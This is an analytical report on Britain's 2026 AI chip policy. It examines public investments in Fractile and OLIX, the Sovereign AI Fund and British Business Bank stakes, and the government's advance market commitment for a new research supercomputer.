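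How many of the promised jobs are created depends on the kind of company that succeeds. At the British chip industry's current ratio of staff to revenue, £37 billion (about $50 billion) in revenue would support about 57,000 jobs, but that ratio includes factory workers. Nvidia had about 36,000 employees worldwide in early 2025 and annual revenue of $130.5 billion. At Nvidia's ratio, $50 billion would support about 14,000 jobs, some of them abroad.

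A large market also doesn't by itself justify investing taxpayers' money. If the expected profits are high, private investors should be willing to fund the companies, and by June they had put about $440 million into Fractile and its British rival OLIX. Ministers argue in the plan that hardware companies still run short of money when they turn a proof of concept into a tested product, and again when they move from their first sales to mass production. That argument is convincing for a small company with an unproven design, but less so for Fractile and OLIX, the two start-ups that ministers praise most often.

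Kendall also responded to critics who think the United States and China have already won the race, partly by listing British firsts, such as the first programmable computer, that have little to do with the present market. Kendall's better argument was that different AI tasks now need different hardware, which gives newcomers openings they lacked when everyone bought the same GPUs. But Nvidia has also seen this change and already sells a specialised inference chip.

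### Security of supply

Ministers also worry that Britain could lose access to the hardware it relies on. Kendall said that five companies control 70% of the world's AI computing, up from about 60% a year earlier. When so few companies control a resource, a single foreign company or government can raise prices or cut off users. But Kendall's figure only measures who has the computing power, and doesn't show that British buyers have struggled to get chips.

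A British chip designer offers less protection than it might seem to, because it depends on foreign factories and largely American design software. The Chinese company Huawei designed its own advanced phone processors, but TSMC manufactured them. In 2020 the US government barred manufacturers from using American technology to make Huawei's chips without a licence, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei. The United States is much less likely to do this to a British company, but an American government friendly enough to allow Fractile's production would probably also let Nvidia sell to Britain.

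Ministers promise in the plan to create a network of trusted manufacturing partners. This could help small companies get their chips made, but the supply chain would still include American technology.

Security of supply is a stronger argument when the danger is commercial. If Nvidia raises its prices or sells out, a data centre that can also use Fractile's chips has an alternative. An American second supplier would offer the same protection, so this is more a reason to encourage competition in general than to encourage British competitors in particular.

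### The shutdown of June 2026

Four days after Kendall launched the plan, British companies did lose access to some foreign AI models. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the order covered the company's own foreign employees, so Anthropic switched off both models for all customers but kept its other models available. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic restored access about two weeks later, after the US government relaxed the controls.

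Hazell (2026) wrote in *UK Sovereign AI* that British firms had already started building on one of the models, and called the shutdown "the entire case for sovereign AI in a single event". Hazell works at the University of Bristol centre that runs Isambard-AI and so has an interest in public spending on British computing, but a firm that rents its AI from abroad can indeed lose it overnight through no fault of its own.

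British chips would not have prevented the loss. The US government had restricted a model, and the companies affected had no copy of its weights to run on any chip. They needed another good model that nobody abroad could switch off. Some could have run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on Nvidia chips already in Britain. Even a ban on chip exports would not stop those chips from working, although it would prevent Britain from buying more. Hazell's own proposed remedy is also a model, Lumen Sovereign, which the British company Cosine is training to write software, with support from Sovereign AI.

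Domestic chips could help in a longer dispute if Britain needed more computing power than it had and foreign factories would still make the chips. They might also make a British model cheaper to run. But the risk of upsetting a British chip supplier would probably not have deterred the US government from issuing the order, since it was willing to let an American company lose the use of its best products at home and abroad.

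### Bargaining power

Kendall argued that a country gains leverage by becoming an "indispensable partner" in the world's technology. Narayan later made the same argument about hardware: "Countries that build chips will build leverage."

Sovereign AI wants to build a "sovereign edge" based on the same idea. It warns that a "sovereign wall" around all AI technology could cut Britain off from foreign breakthroughs, and plans to focus on five fields: medical research, efficient computing, AI for science, new kinds of model, and AI governance and safety. Britain would still rely on foreign companies for most of its computing. In the week of the plan's launch, AMD pledged up to £2 billion over five years and the data-centre company Nebius pledged about £1.7 billion, according to Hazell. Together, these pledges are worth more than three times as much as the plan.

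The Dutch company ASML shows how valuable this kind of strength can be. It alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, so every leading chipmaker depends on it. But the Netherlands has had to share control of that advantage. It has kept those machines out of China since 2019, largely because of American pressure.

Fractile's position is much weaker than ASML's because its customers could turn to d-Matrix, Cerebras or Nvidia. To use its chips as a threat, ministers would have to restrict exports, which would hurt a company the state partly owns and send its customers to competitors. The state would have real leverage only if Fractile's chips were so much better that a foreign AI company could not easily replace them.

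A gentler kind of influence is more realistic. Oliver Ilott, a senior DSIT official, argued at London Tech Week that investments like the plan would earn Britain a place in global discussions, Hazell reported. Kendall hopes to invest jointly with other medium-sized powers in areas where they share an advantage, and good chip companies would give Britain something to contribute. But the benefit is hard to measure. Kendall's clearest example of other countries wanting to work with Britain was the AI Security Institute, a public body that tests AI models, rather than a chip company.

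### Inventions that earn money elsewhere

In the plan's foreword, Kendall complains that others too often turn British ideas into products abroad. Google bought the London AI company DeepMind in 2014, and SoftBank bought Arm in 2016 and Graphcore in 2024. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, told London Tech Week that British technology companies should "start here, scale here and stay here" (Computer Weekly, *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment*). The Next Web, citing the *Telegraph*, described the planned chip purchases as a way to stop companies from leaving.

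DeepMind's history is a good reason not to treat every foreign takeover as a loss. Google paid for years of research in London that DeepMind could not have funded from its own sales. David Silver, one of DeepMind's leading researchers, later founded Ineffable Intelligence, in which the Sovereign AI Fund now owns shares. A British owner might have kept more of the profit in Britain, but only if it had been willing to cover DeepMind's losses for as long as Google did.

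The plan also does little to keep companies in Britain. Raconteur pointed out that ministers "want" British designs in the new supercomputer but have not reserved the chip money for them, and that several prominent British chip companies have foreign owners. Reserving the money could leave researchers with a worse machine. The government also wants to attract work from companies with headquarters abroad, and it chose an American firm to lead the new venture fund.

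A DSIT spokesperson told Raconteur that the plan supports British chip firms "at every stage, from invention through to procurement and scaling". This is a fair description of the help on offer, which may persuade some founders to stay but does not oblige them to.

### The investment in OLIX

The Sovereign AI Fund next bought shares in OLIX, a London chip company with offices in Bristol. The government dated the announcement 30 July and published it on 3 August. James Dacombe founded OLIX in 2024, and the company had raised $220 million earlier in 2026. It is designing a family of inference chips that each specialise in one part of a model's work, which suits the different demands of prefill and decode.

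OLIX was worth more than $1 billion and raised a nine-figure sum in the new round. The government did not disclose its contribution. If the Fund kept to its usual £10 million limit, it received at most about 1.3% of the company.

When the state bought Fractile shares in November, it became a part-owner of two direct competitors. Private venture firms often avoid this because founders fear that an investor will pass their secrets to a rival. A government has a better reason to invest in rivals, since it wants Britain to have at least one successful AI chip company and can't know which one will succeed. But it has to keep each company's information confidential, especially when both are competing for its chip orders.

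In the OLIX announcement, officials also defined a company "firmly anchored in the UK" as one that has its founders, its leadership, its operating headquarters or a large proportion of its staff in Britain. Meeting one of these criteria is apparently enough, and British ownership is not among them.

### A change of government

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister on 20 July 2026 (Frayer, 2026, *Andy Burnham becomes U.K. prime minister*), before the OLIX announcement. Kendall left the government's technology post that day and Patrick Vallance resigned as science minister (Times Higher Education, 2026, *Patrick Vallance and Liz Kendall leave DSIT roles in reshuffle*). The UK government's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026) lists Jonathan Reynolds as the new business secretary, with responsibility for science and innovation, and John Healey as chancellor.

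According to the UK government, Burnham moved AI strategy to the Cabinet Office and created an AI Taskforce there, supported by a prime ministerial adviser. Government Technology's *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government* (2026) reported that Narayan stayed on as AI minister, in a joint post at the Cabinet Office and the business department. Narayan now attends cabinet, which Tech.eu's *AI minister to attend cabinet, as DSIT axed* (2026) presented as a promotion for the role.

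The Institute for Government, a think tank, also criticised the decision to break up DSIT, calling DSIT "a department that made sense" because it had brought related policies together. The hardware plan particularly needs this coordination, since its grants, purchases and investments have to reach the same companies at the right time.

The policy changed little under Burnham. The Fund announced the OLIX investment only ten days after he took office, so it had probably done most of the work under Starmer. The new ministers repeated the 5% claim almost word for word, and added Burnham's themes of "modern reindustrialisation" and growth "in every postcode". Kendall had promised to award the plan's £150 million advance market commitment in the summer, but ministers did not announce the contracts until December. The reorganisation may have contributed to the delay, but any government would find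 it difficult to order chips that nobody has yet manufactured.

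## August to November 2026: the funding round and the size of the public stake

On 19 August, about two weeks after the government announced its investment in OLIX, Bloomberg reported that Fractile was in advanced talks to raise about $600 million at a pre-money valuation of $6.5 billion, more than six times its valuation in May. Dina (2026), in *Fractile in talks to raise at a $6.5bn valuation*, relayed the report and attributed the jump to a new customer, Anthropic, which had reached an initial agreement to buy roughly $250 million of Fractile's chips.

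### The Anthropic order

An order of that size would be worth more than 90 times Graphcore's 2022 revenue. Investors could also treat it as an expert buyer's opinion of the technology. Anthropic runs some of the world's most heavily used models, so its engineers can judge what a faster inference chip is worth and whether a design is likely to work. Their interest is better evidence than Fractile's own speed claims, although they too can only have seen designs and prototypes.

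It is unclear how firm the order is. In November the *Financial Times* described Anthropic only as interested in becoming an early customer, according to Stanciuc. Both newspapers relied on unnamed people, and Fractile and Anthropic declined to comment on the August report. The two accounts are consistent if the agreement is preliminary and Anthropic does not have to buy until the chips meet certain targets. Few companies would commit $250 million unconditionally to a chip that nobody has yet manufactured in quantity. Dina reports that Fractile hoped to expand the contract, though the two sides had not agreed on the amount.

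Even if Anthropic takes the whole order, the order is far too small to justify the price investors paid. Fractile's valuation rose by about $5.5 billion between May and August, which is 22 times the value of the order. If Fractile keeps half of each sale after manufacturing costs, the order would leave $125 million for salaries, software and the next chip. Investors must be expecting much larger orders to follow, from Anthropic or others.

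### The terms of the round

On 11 November, Fractile announced that it had raised $720 million at a post-money valuation of $7 billion. This was $120 million more than it had expected to raise in August. Goodwin said the money would help the company move faster towards shipping its first chips and systems, which it plans to do in 2027 (EconoTimes, *UK Public Funds Back Fractile in AI Chip Round Above £500 Million*, 2026).

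Four American venture firms led the round: Thrive Capital, Founders Fund, Lightspeed and Redpoint. Founders Fund had also co-led the May round. Evertiq lists more than a dozen other investors, including the Sovereign AI Fund, the British Business Bank and the large American asset managers BlackRock and T. Rowe Price. Another is CapitalG, which belongs to Alphabet. Alphabet also owns Google, which designs its own AI chips and competes with Fractile.

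The London venture firm Balderton also invested, and the Fund's chair, James Wise, is a partner there. If both investors paid the same price, Balderton did not gain directly at the taxpayer's expense. But government backing can make a young company more attractive to customers and later investors, which would benefit Balderton as a part-owner. The Fund should therefore be able to show that Wise took no part in its decision.

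Ministers described the round as worth "over £500 million" and the company as worth "over £5 billion". These are the dollar figures converted into pounds and rounded down. At the mid-November exchange rate of about $1.32 to the pound, $720 million is £545 million and $7 billion is £5.3 billion. The August figure of $6.5 billion would have been only £4.9 billion, so the government's valuation must include the new money.

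The August and November valuations don't quite match. Subtracting $720 million from $7 billion gives a pre-money valuation of $6.28 billion, a little below the $6.5 billion Bloomberg reported. The price may have moved during the talks, or somebody may have rounded a figure. Another possible reason, according to Dina, is that some of the money was coming in at a lower valuation.

The share of Fractile that the investors received depends on whether they all paid the same price. If they did, $720 million bought 10.3% of the company. If $100 million instead came in at half the price, that money bought 2.9% and the other $620 million bought 8.9%, for a total of 11.7% after rounding. Investors who paid the lower price would own twice as much for each pound. The Sovereign AI Fund promises to invest on market terms, but that does not establish which price it paid.

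### How much the state put in

The amount each state investor contributed is not public. EconoTimes reported on the day of the announcement that the government had not disclosed the amounts. Twelve days later, Business Quarter's *British Business Bank acquires £43m Oxford stake* (2026) described the Bank's investment in Fractile without giving a sum.

The only reported figure for the Fund's investment comes from the *Telegraph*. According to Telecompaper's *UK Sovereign AI Fund invests in AI chip start-up Fractile*, the newspaper reported shortly before the announcement that the Fund was investing "hundreds of millions of pounds" in a round of about $700 million. The newspaper was right about the Fund's involvement and close on the size of the round, so its figure for the investment has some credibility.

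Its figure for the Fund's investment is still hard to believe. "Hundreds of millions" means at least £200 million, which would be 37% of the whole round, a third of the Fund's money and 20 times the £10 million maximum stated on Sovereign AI's website. The Fund's board can approve exceptional investments, so it could have invested more than the maximum. But an investor that supplied more than a third of the round would normally have led it, and four other firms led this one. The round raised hundreds of millions of pounds in total, and somebody may have mistaken that total for the Fund's investment. The Fund is much more likely to have invested around £10 million.

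The Fund's extra money from the October Budget, which the Cabinet Office mentioned in the Fractile announcement, does not change this estimate much. Even if the Fund had put HM Treasury's full £60 million into Fractile, it would have bought only 1.1% of the company. The Treasury also said the increase would partly help the Fund expand into physical AI, which includes robots and other machines.

The British Business Bank could have invested more. According to Startup Mag, it raised its limit for direct investment in one company from £15 million to £60 million, and it has since raised the limit again to £75 million. It has also gone beyond that. The British Business Bank committed £100 million to Oxford Quantum Circuits, a quantum computing company in which it had already invested £7 million. A large investment in Fractile was therefore possible, but the Bank's other purchases point to a smaller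 one:

| Company | Size of round | Bank's contribution | Bank's share of the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Quantum Circuits (quantum computers) | £260m | £100m | 38% |
| 9fin (financial data) | $170m | $20m | 12% |
| Kraken (energy software) | $1bn | £25m | About 3% |
| Wayve (self-driving cars) | $1.2bn | £25m | About 3% |
| Ineffable Intelligence (AI) | $1.1bn | $20m | About 2% |

The Kraken and Wayve figures come from an article by the Bank, published by the trade body UK Private Capital (2026), and the 9fin figures come from Financial IT's *British Business Bank Invests $20m in Fintech Company 9fin* (2026). The Bank contributed between about £15 million and £25 million to each of the three rounds of $1 billion or more. Its direct investments in life sciences are smaller still, averaging about £11 million across 28 companies, based on the totals in Wraight's *British Business Bank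 life sciences backing passes £1bn* (2026).

Fractile's round was smaller than those three, but it was just as international and had plenty of private investors. The Bank probably contributed £15 million to £40 million, since £40 million is the top of its usual range for a first purchase. With £10 million from the Fund, the state would have paid £25 million to £50 million and would own between 0.5% and 0.9% of Fractile. This estimate is based on past behaviour and would be wrong if the state made an unusually large investment this time.

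It is odd that the Bank has not disclosed its contribution, because it did so for all five companies in the table. The Fund's practice of not commenting on individual sums doesn't explain this, since the Bank published its figure for Ineffable's round even though the Fund, which also invested, did not. Fractile may have asked for confidentiality, or the Bank may publish the figure later in its annual report.

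Outsiders may be able to calculate the stake before then. A private British company must report changes in its shareholders and their holdings to the public register at least once a year. Fractile's next list should show the public investors, unless they hold their shares through another company. Parliament could also ask for the figure. The price is already public, so there is little commercial reason to hide the amount once the round is over, and taxpayers can't judge an investment without knowing its size.

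### What the stake could return

At $1.32 to the pound, £10 million is $13.2 million, or 0.19% of a company worth $7 billion. The table shows what stakes of different sizes would return if somebody bought the whole company. It leaves out later dilution and any right to receive money before other shareholders. The last row shows what £10 million would have bought in May.

| Investment | Share of Fractile | Sale for $1bn | Sale for $7bn | Sale for $30bn |
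|---|---|---|---|---|
| £10m in November | 0.19% | £1.4m | £10m | £43m |
| £40m in November | 0.75% | £5.7m | £40m | £171m |
| £100m in November | 1.9% | £14m | £100m | £429m |
| £200m in November | 3.8% | £29m | £200m | £857m |
| £10m in May | 1.2% | £9m | £63m | £272m |

The May figure assumes that the $1 billion valuation included the new money. At the exchange rate City AM used then, £10 million would have bought 1.33% of Fractile, and November's new shares would have diluted that stake to 1.2%. The price of a stake of a given size rose more than sixfold in six months. Fractile could therefore lose most of its November value and an investor who bought in May would still nearly break even.

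The Fund was already investing by May and could have bought a meaningful share of Fractile then within its normal limit. At OLIX, a chip company at a similar stage, £10 million bought up to 1.3%. The right moment to invest is easier to pick in hindsight, since in May nobody had reported an order from Anthropic, and very few start-ups become seven times as valuable in half a year. But ministers created the Fund to take early risks with small sums.

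The Fund's later purchase also weakens one of the main arguments for state venture capital, that profits on a few successes can pay for many failures. If Fractile sold for $30 billion, more than four times its present value, £10 million would become £43 million. The £33 million profit would cover just over three failed investments of £10 million. Private venture funds depend on owning 10% or 20% of their best companies, because a tiny share of even a very successful company would not cover their other losses.

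If Fractile will either sell for $30 billion or become worthless, the state breaks even on average only if the chance of a sale is at least 7 in 30, or 23%. If Fractile first has to issue new shares amounting to a fifth of the company, the state's proceeds from the sale fall from £43 million to £34 million, and the break-even chance rises to 29%. Fractile may have that good a chance, given its possible $250 million customer, but Graphcore's investors also thought they had a good chance in 2020.

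A sale at a low price might turn out better for the state than the table suggests, because venture investors usually get their money back first. Fractile has raised about $980 million in private money. If all investors have equal rights to be repaid before other shareholders, a $1 billion sale would return about £10 million on a £10 million state investment, instead of £1.4 million. Founders and staff would share about $20 million. At $500 million, investors would get back about half their money, and staff with ordinary shares would get nothing, as happened at Graphcore.

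These rights make the public investment safer, but if the company sold for a low price, the state would recover its money partly at the expense of engineers who might otherwise start their own companies.

### Whether Fractile needed public money

The Cabinet Office said the Bank's support would help Fractile get the long-term capital it needs to expand. Fractile had little trouble raising that capital. By August it expected to raise about $600 million, and it eventually raised 20% more. A public contribution of £25 million to £50 million would have been 5% to 9% of the round. The company could have gone ahead without the public money, and one of the private investors would probably have bought more.

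The public investors may not have displaced other investors. A company can enlarge a round to make room for a shareholder it wants, and Fractile's grew by about £90 million between August and November. If Fractile did this, the public money gave it extra cash, and the existing shareholders accepted slightly more dilution in return. But £30 million is a small addition for a company that has just raised half a billion pounds. It might pay for more engineers or a spare set of test chips, but it would be unlikely to decide whether the product works.

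The Bank's main argument is that there is too little British money for growing companies. Its investment chief, Leandros Kalisperas, told ICAEW that the problem lay in rounds "of Series C and above", the stage Fractile had reached.

Fractile's round supports the diagnosis, since American investors led it and the asset managers that joined were also American. If Fractile succeeds, most of the profit on the new shares will go abroad, and a public stake of under 1% hardly changes that. To buy a quarter of the new shares, the state would have had to invest about £136 million, which is most of what the Bank could invest in two companies combined under its normal limit.

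Kalisperas has a more ambitious aim, which is to persuade pension funds to follow. In June the investment chief asked people to see the Bank's activity as a "clear signal to UK institutional capital", according to Young. The Bank has also told the UK Parliament that it hopes its finance is "catalytic to private money". There is no sign yet that this worked at Fractile, whose named investors include no British pension fund. A single round is a weak test, because some pension funds may have money in the funds that invested, and pension trustees take years to change their policies. Still, a pension fund looking for evidence that British technology companies are worth buying will probably pay more attention to Thrive and Lightspeed than to a small public stake.

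Oxford Quantum Circuits is a better example of public money making a difference. The Bank had supported the company since 2022 and supplied 38% of its latest round. Without the Bank, the company would have had to raise £100 million elsewhere or manage with £160 million. Private investors led the round, which gave the Bank some protection against backing a company that nobody else believed in.

£10 million would also matter more to companies earlier in their development, for which it might be the whole round. Business Quarter cites the Bank's own research, which found that investment in British university spinouts fell by 51% in 2025 and the number of deals by 33%. A few large rounds can sharply change a year's total, but the fall in deals suggests that many smaller companies also had trouble raising money.

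Profit is a simpler reason to invest in Fractile. The state is allowed to buy shares because it expects them to rise, and a fund that refused every popular company would have weaker ones to choose from. But ministers can't use that argument and also present the investment as help that Fractile needed. In purely financial terms, the state bought a very small stake in an expensive company, later than it could have.

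The shares may also help the government decide whether to order Fractile's chips, because shareholders often receive information about a company's progress that outsiders don't. The Fund can also help Fractile recruit engineers from abroad through its fast visas. These benefits are reasonable, but a small stake would be enough to get them, so they would justify an investment of £10 million more easily than one of £200 million.

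### The Bank's other links to Fractile

On 23 November the Bank bought a £43 million stake in Oxford Science Enterprises, which was Fractile's first investor. Oxford Science Enterprises creates and invests in companies based on research at the University of Oxford. It and the Bank had already invested together in ten Oxford spinouts, according to Tech.eu's *BBB invests £43M in Oxford University spinout backer* (2026), and Fractile was the tenth, according to Business Quarter.

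The Bank now owns shares in Fractile directly and has indirect interests through its stake in Oxford Science Enterprises and its money with Kindred Capital, which helped lead the seed round in 2024. The size of the indirect interests depends on how many shares those two investors have kept. They bought when Fractile was worth a tiny fraction of its present value, so their early stakes could prove much more profitable than the Bank's direct purchase. But the Bank bought into Oxford Science Enterprises only after Fractile's value had risen sharply, so the price it paid may already have reflected much of the gain.

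Some British institutional money has reached Fractile through its earliest backer, Oxford Science Enterprises, whose shareholders include Aviva, M&G and Legal & General. These institutions manage pensions and savings for millions of people in Britain, though none of the three is named in the November round. Their indirect investment also complicates the claim that British institutions stay away from companies like Fractile.

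The £43 million is probably close to what the Bank and the Fund together put into Fractile, and it could support many more companies. Oxford Science Enterprises has helped establish more than 125 since 2015. Its chief executive, Ed Bussey, said that closer access to long-term British capital would help these companies beyond their first funding rounds. But Business Quarter points out that the announcement did not specify whether the Bank bought new or existing shares. If it bought existing shares, the money went to their previous owners, and Oxford Science Enterprises has no more to invest than before.

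## December 2026: the government's order for Fractile hardware and what it adds to British computing

Two weeks after the British Business Bank bought into Oxford Science Enterprises, the government also became a customer of Fractile. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade announced contracts worth £146.8 million for Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, an Oxford company whose processors calculate with light. It published the announcement on 7 December 2026, though the text is dated 6 December. The hardware will go into a new £750 million supercomputer for the AI Research Resource.

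EconoTimes' *U.K. Awards £146.8 Million AI Hardware Contracts to Three Firms* (2026) noted that the government gave no figure for each company and no delivery timetable. Nor did the government explain why the total was £3.2 million below the £150 million budget. An equal split would give each company £48.9 million, or about $65 million, which is about a quarter of the order Anthropic may place with Fractile. The real split could be very uneven, because the three companies' products are at different stages.

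The contracts are separate from the £140 million that ministers announced for eleven quantum computing companies at about the same time. Tech.eu's *UK backs quantum computing with £140 million in push to reindustrialise Britain* (2026) covers both.

### A year from promise to contract

The government first made the offer in November 2025, when UK ministers promised in *AI to power national renewal as government announces billions of additional investment* to act as a "first customer" for hardware start-ups that "struggle to get off the ground without investment". They set aside up to £100 million, subject to due diligence. Narayan (2025) added in *New Measures Harnessing AI to Deliver National Renewal*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, that companies would have to reach a performance benchmark before the government bought their chips. Kendall admitted at the time that £100 million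 "sounds small", according to *UK government will buy tech to boost AI sector* (Smyth and Heikkilä, 2025).

In its June 2026 hardware plan, the government raised the sum to £150 million and promised an award that summer. Officials still expected to make the award that summer when, on 29 July, they updated DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), which invited universities and other research bodies to host the new supercomputer. The award came more than four months after that update.

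A government contract in the summer might have helped Fractile to persuade investors, but the order was delayed until December, when the company had already raised about $980 million in private money. By then, neither Fractile nor OLIX, which was worth more than $1 billion, resembled the struggling start-ups that ministers had described a year earlier.

It was also unclear until the award whether ministers would buy only from British companies. In June they promised to buy chips from "innovative startups and British firms", and RCR Wireless' *UK pumps money into sovereign AI* (2026) pointed out that these could be the same companies or two different groups. All three winners were British. Ministers had a legal reason to be vague, because Britain belongs to the World Trade Organization's Government Procurement Agreement, which generally stops members from favouring their own suppliers in large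 public purchases. The agreement has exceptions, including one for prototypes that a company develops at the buyer's request.

### How an advance market commitment works

The government calls its purchase the first of its kind, according to *UK backs three AI chip firms with major contracts* (Daws, 2026). That may be true for AI chips, but the method is older.

In an advance market commitment, a buyer writes a specification for a product that doesn't exist yet and promises to spend a certain sum on products that meet it. Companies then decide whether the promised sales justify finishing their designs. If a finished product passes the buyer's tests, the company delivers the agreed quantity and is paid. Otherwise, the buyer keeps the money and the company bears the loss.

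Michael Kremer and other economists developed the idea for vaccines against diseases of poor countries, where drug companies expected few sales. In 2009 five governments, including Britain's, and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia in children. Manufacturers agreed to supply suitable vaccines for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose, and the donors paid an extra $3.50 on the early doses. The leading vaccines were already close to approval, so the pledge probably did more to expand production than to start new research. The government's order will probably do the same at Fractile, which had enough money to finish its first chip by May.

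Smyth and Heikkilä reported that the government modelled its chip commitment on Britain's purchases of COVID vaccines. In 2020 ministers ordered several vaccines before regulators had approved any of them, choosing different technologies because some were likely to fail. The chip contracts spread the risk similarly, since Fractile, OLIX and Lumai are each trying a different design. But Britain paid vaccine manufacturers large sums in advance, some of which it could not have recovered if the vaccines had failed. Under a pure advance market commitment, the supplier bears that risk.

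A good specification is harder to write for a chip than for a vaccine, because a chip usually goes out of date sooner. One that beats Nvidia's best in 2026 may be ordinary by 2028. If the government sets a fixed target, such as a number of tokens a second, companies know exactly what to build, but the state may buy outdated machines. Comparing each chip with the best one on sale at delivery protects the state better, but it makes the supplier's payment depend partly on what Nvidia does.

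The choice of test matters as much as the target, because a chip like Fractile's should do well with long conversations and few users, and much less well with short ones and many users. A fair test would use several models that researchers run, and measure the cost and energy per token at a given speed for each user. It would also measure how much of the researchers' existing software works without changes, since software was one of Graphcore's weak points. Narayan's letter refers to a "high-performance" benchmark but does not define it.

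Fractile has no finished chip, so if the benchmark still applies, the company has yet to meet it. If it never does, the state's loss would depend on when the payments are due. The table shows three possible arrangements for a £50 million order. In the staged version, the government would pay 20% on signing, 30% when a prototype passes its tests and the remaining 50% when the full system passes.

| What happens | Paid under payment on delivery | Paid in stages | Paid in advance |
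|---|---|---|---|
| The company never produces a working prototype | £0 | £10m | £50m |
| The prototype passes but the full system fails | £0 | £25m | £50m |
| The full system passes | £50m | £50m | £50m |

Payment on delivery is safest for taxpayers, but the company has to pay its manufacturers before it receives any money. If manufacturing costs half the price, Fractile would need £25 million for this order, which it can easily afford. A smaller company might have to sell more shares to raise that much, losing one of the main advantages of having an order. The government could reasonably pay Lumai in stages and Fractile only on delivery.

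Late delivery could be expensive even if the state had paid nothing for the chips, because the host would have installed power and cooling for machines that hadn't arrived. The contracts should therefore have a cut-off date after which the government can spend the money on other hardware.

### What a first customer provides

In the early 1960s the US government bought almost all the integrated circuits that American companies made, mainly for missiles and the Apollo space programme. Manufacturers learned to make them more cheaply, and commercial buyers followed. Britain's order is worth £146.8 million (about $194 million), which Nvidia's data-centre business takes in roughly four hours, so it is too small to bring down manufacturing costs as the American orders did.

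Even a small order can give a company a credible customer and a test in real use, which another investor can't. The UK government argues in its hardware plan that technologies are proven when customers use them, and that many companies will not get past the prototype stage without credible early customers. A working installation exposes faults that don't appear in a laboratory, such as a network that slows down when hundreds of chips are busy. Once the company knows about such faults, it can use investors' money to fix them.

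An order also helps with suppliers. Memory and chip manufacturers must decide months in advance how much to produce for each customer, and a start-up with a signed contract is a less risky customer than one with only a forecast. A bank may also lend against the contract.

Fractile needs this help less than most start-ups because it may already have Anthropic as a customer. But Anthropic would probably adapt a few of its own models to the chips and keep the results private, whereas the AI Research Resource has users in many fields who run many models and publish their work. If Fractile's hardware serves them well, their results will give other buyers much better evidence than the company's own speed claims. The order also carries a risk for Fractile, because poor results would make one of its first installations a public failure.

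Lumai probably has more to gain. In April 2026 it offered its first server, Iris Nova, to cloud companies and research institutions for evaluation. Salmon (2026), in *Lumai launches optical Iris Nova server for AI inference*, reported that Lumai describes it as the first optical system to run language models with billions of weights in real time. In optical processors of this general kind, panels dim beams of light in proportion to a model's weights, and detectors add up the light that gets through. This can do a lot of arithmetic with little energy, but the processor still has to read the weights from memory. In principle, this approach suits reading long prompts better than writing answers, so Lumai's servers could complement Fractile's.

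The government expects the contracts to create more than 450 jobs, or one for every £326,000. This would be expensive for a job-creation scheme, but the state also receives the hardware. Some of the jobs would probably have been created anyway, because Fractile was already recruiting in February, before it had the government's order or most of its investors' money.

### The machine that will use the chips

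The new supercomputer will combine several kinds of processor. Its core, which DSIT calls a "spine", will use general-purpose AI hardware from an established company, most likely GPUs. It will be surrounded by several groups of specialised inference hardware, along with storage, networking and possibly a quantum computer. Software will divide the work among them.

That software may be the hardest part. It would have to send a long prompt to the GPUs, then move the resulting KV cache to a Fractile or OLIX system, which would generate the answer. Moving 10 gigabytes of cache over a 50-gigabyte-a-second link takes a fifth of a second, which hardly matters if the answer takes a minute but would roughly double the wait for a very short one. The software would also have to work with programs from three new suppliers while those programs are still changing. Callosum, the first company in which the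 Sovereign AI Fund bought shares, writes software for this kind of system and would be an obvious candidate to supply it.

DSIT plans to spend the £750 million as follows:

| Part of the budget | Amount |
|---|---|
| Advance market commitment, now £146.8m in contracts | £150m |
| Another purchase of specialised hardware | £250m |
| Hardware from established suppliers, the data centre and its infrastructure | £350m |

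The commitment covers a fifth of the machine's budget, and Fractile's share would be about 6.5% of the budget if the commitment were split equally. The £250 million purchase is therefore a larger opportunity. A company whose chips do well in the first purchase would have a strong case for winning part of the next, if the government has enough results before it has to choose.

British researchers, small and medium-sized companies and public bodies can use the AI Research Resource free of charge. Goodwin named the AI Security Institute, the public body that tests AI models, as one that would benefit. The supercomputer is meant for running models on a large scale, including AI agents that carry out long tasks. It can only run models whose weights its users have, so a researcher could use it for an open-weight model or a British one, but would still have to go to Anthropic or OpenAI to use most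 of those companies' models.

DSIT wants a first phase, including the hardware from the advance market commitment, to start in early 2028. Fractile plans to launch its first chip in 2027, so a delay of more than a few months could make it miss the early 2028 start. DSIT scheduled the full machine for the financial year 2029/30, which fits the 2030 date Sifted reported. In July, DSIT was still looking for a host and asked candidates how they would install and support untested hardware. Whichever site is chosen will need enough power and cooling in little more than a year.

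Electricity will be a large part of the cost, because the finished machine would draw 20 to 30 megawatts. At an assumed price of 20p per kilowatt-hour, running it at 30 megawatts would cost about £53 million a year. Over five years, that would come to more than a third of the build budget. Chips that did the same work with half the power would save a lot of money over the machine's life, so the government has a practical reason to try new designs, wherever they come from.

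### How large is it?

The machine will be large for public research and small by the standards of the AI industry. Isambard-AI, the biggest machine the AI Research Resource has now, uses about 5 megawatts, so the new one would use four to six times as much. Private companies are building on another scale:

| Site | Planned or stated power |
|---|---|
| New supercomputer, first phase | Up to 10 MW |
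| New supercomputer, complete | 20–30 MW |
| IREN's campus in Childress, Texas | 750 MW |
| South Wales AI Growth Zone, by the early 2030s | Over 1,000 MW |

The Texas campus belongs to IREN, a data-centre company that signed a $9.7 billion contract to supply Microsoft with computing on Nvidia chips (Gulf Today, 2025). That contract is worth almost ten times the British machine's budget. The South Wales zone is a group of sites for private data centres, and the supercomputer would use at most 3% as much power as the zone.

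Thirty megawatts could power about 15,000 Nvidia GB300 processors if none of the power went to cooling, since a rack of 72 draws roughly 140 kilowatts. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia-Backed AI Startup Firmus Signs New Contract Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that one customer of Firmus, an Australian start-up, ordered about 18,400 of them for a data centre in Melbourne. In Britain, the UK government reported in 2025 that the company AI Pathfinder was spending £150 million on its first group of GPUs, about as much as ministers have now spent on all three chip companies.

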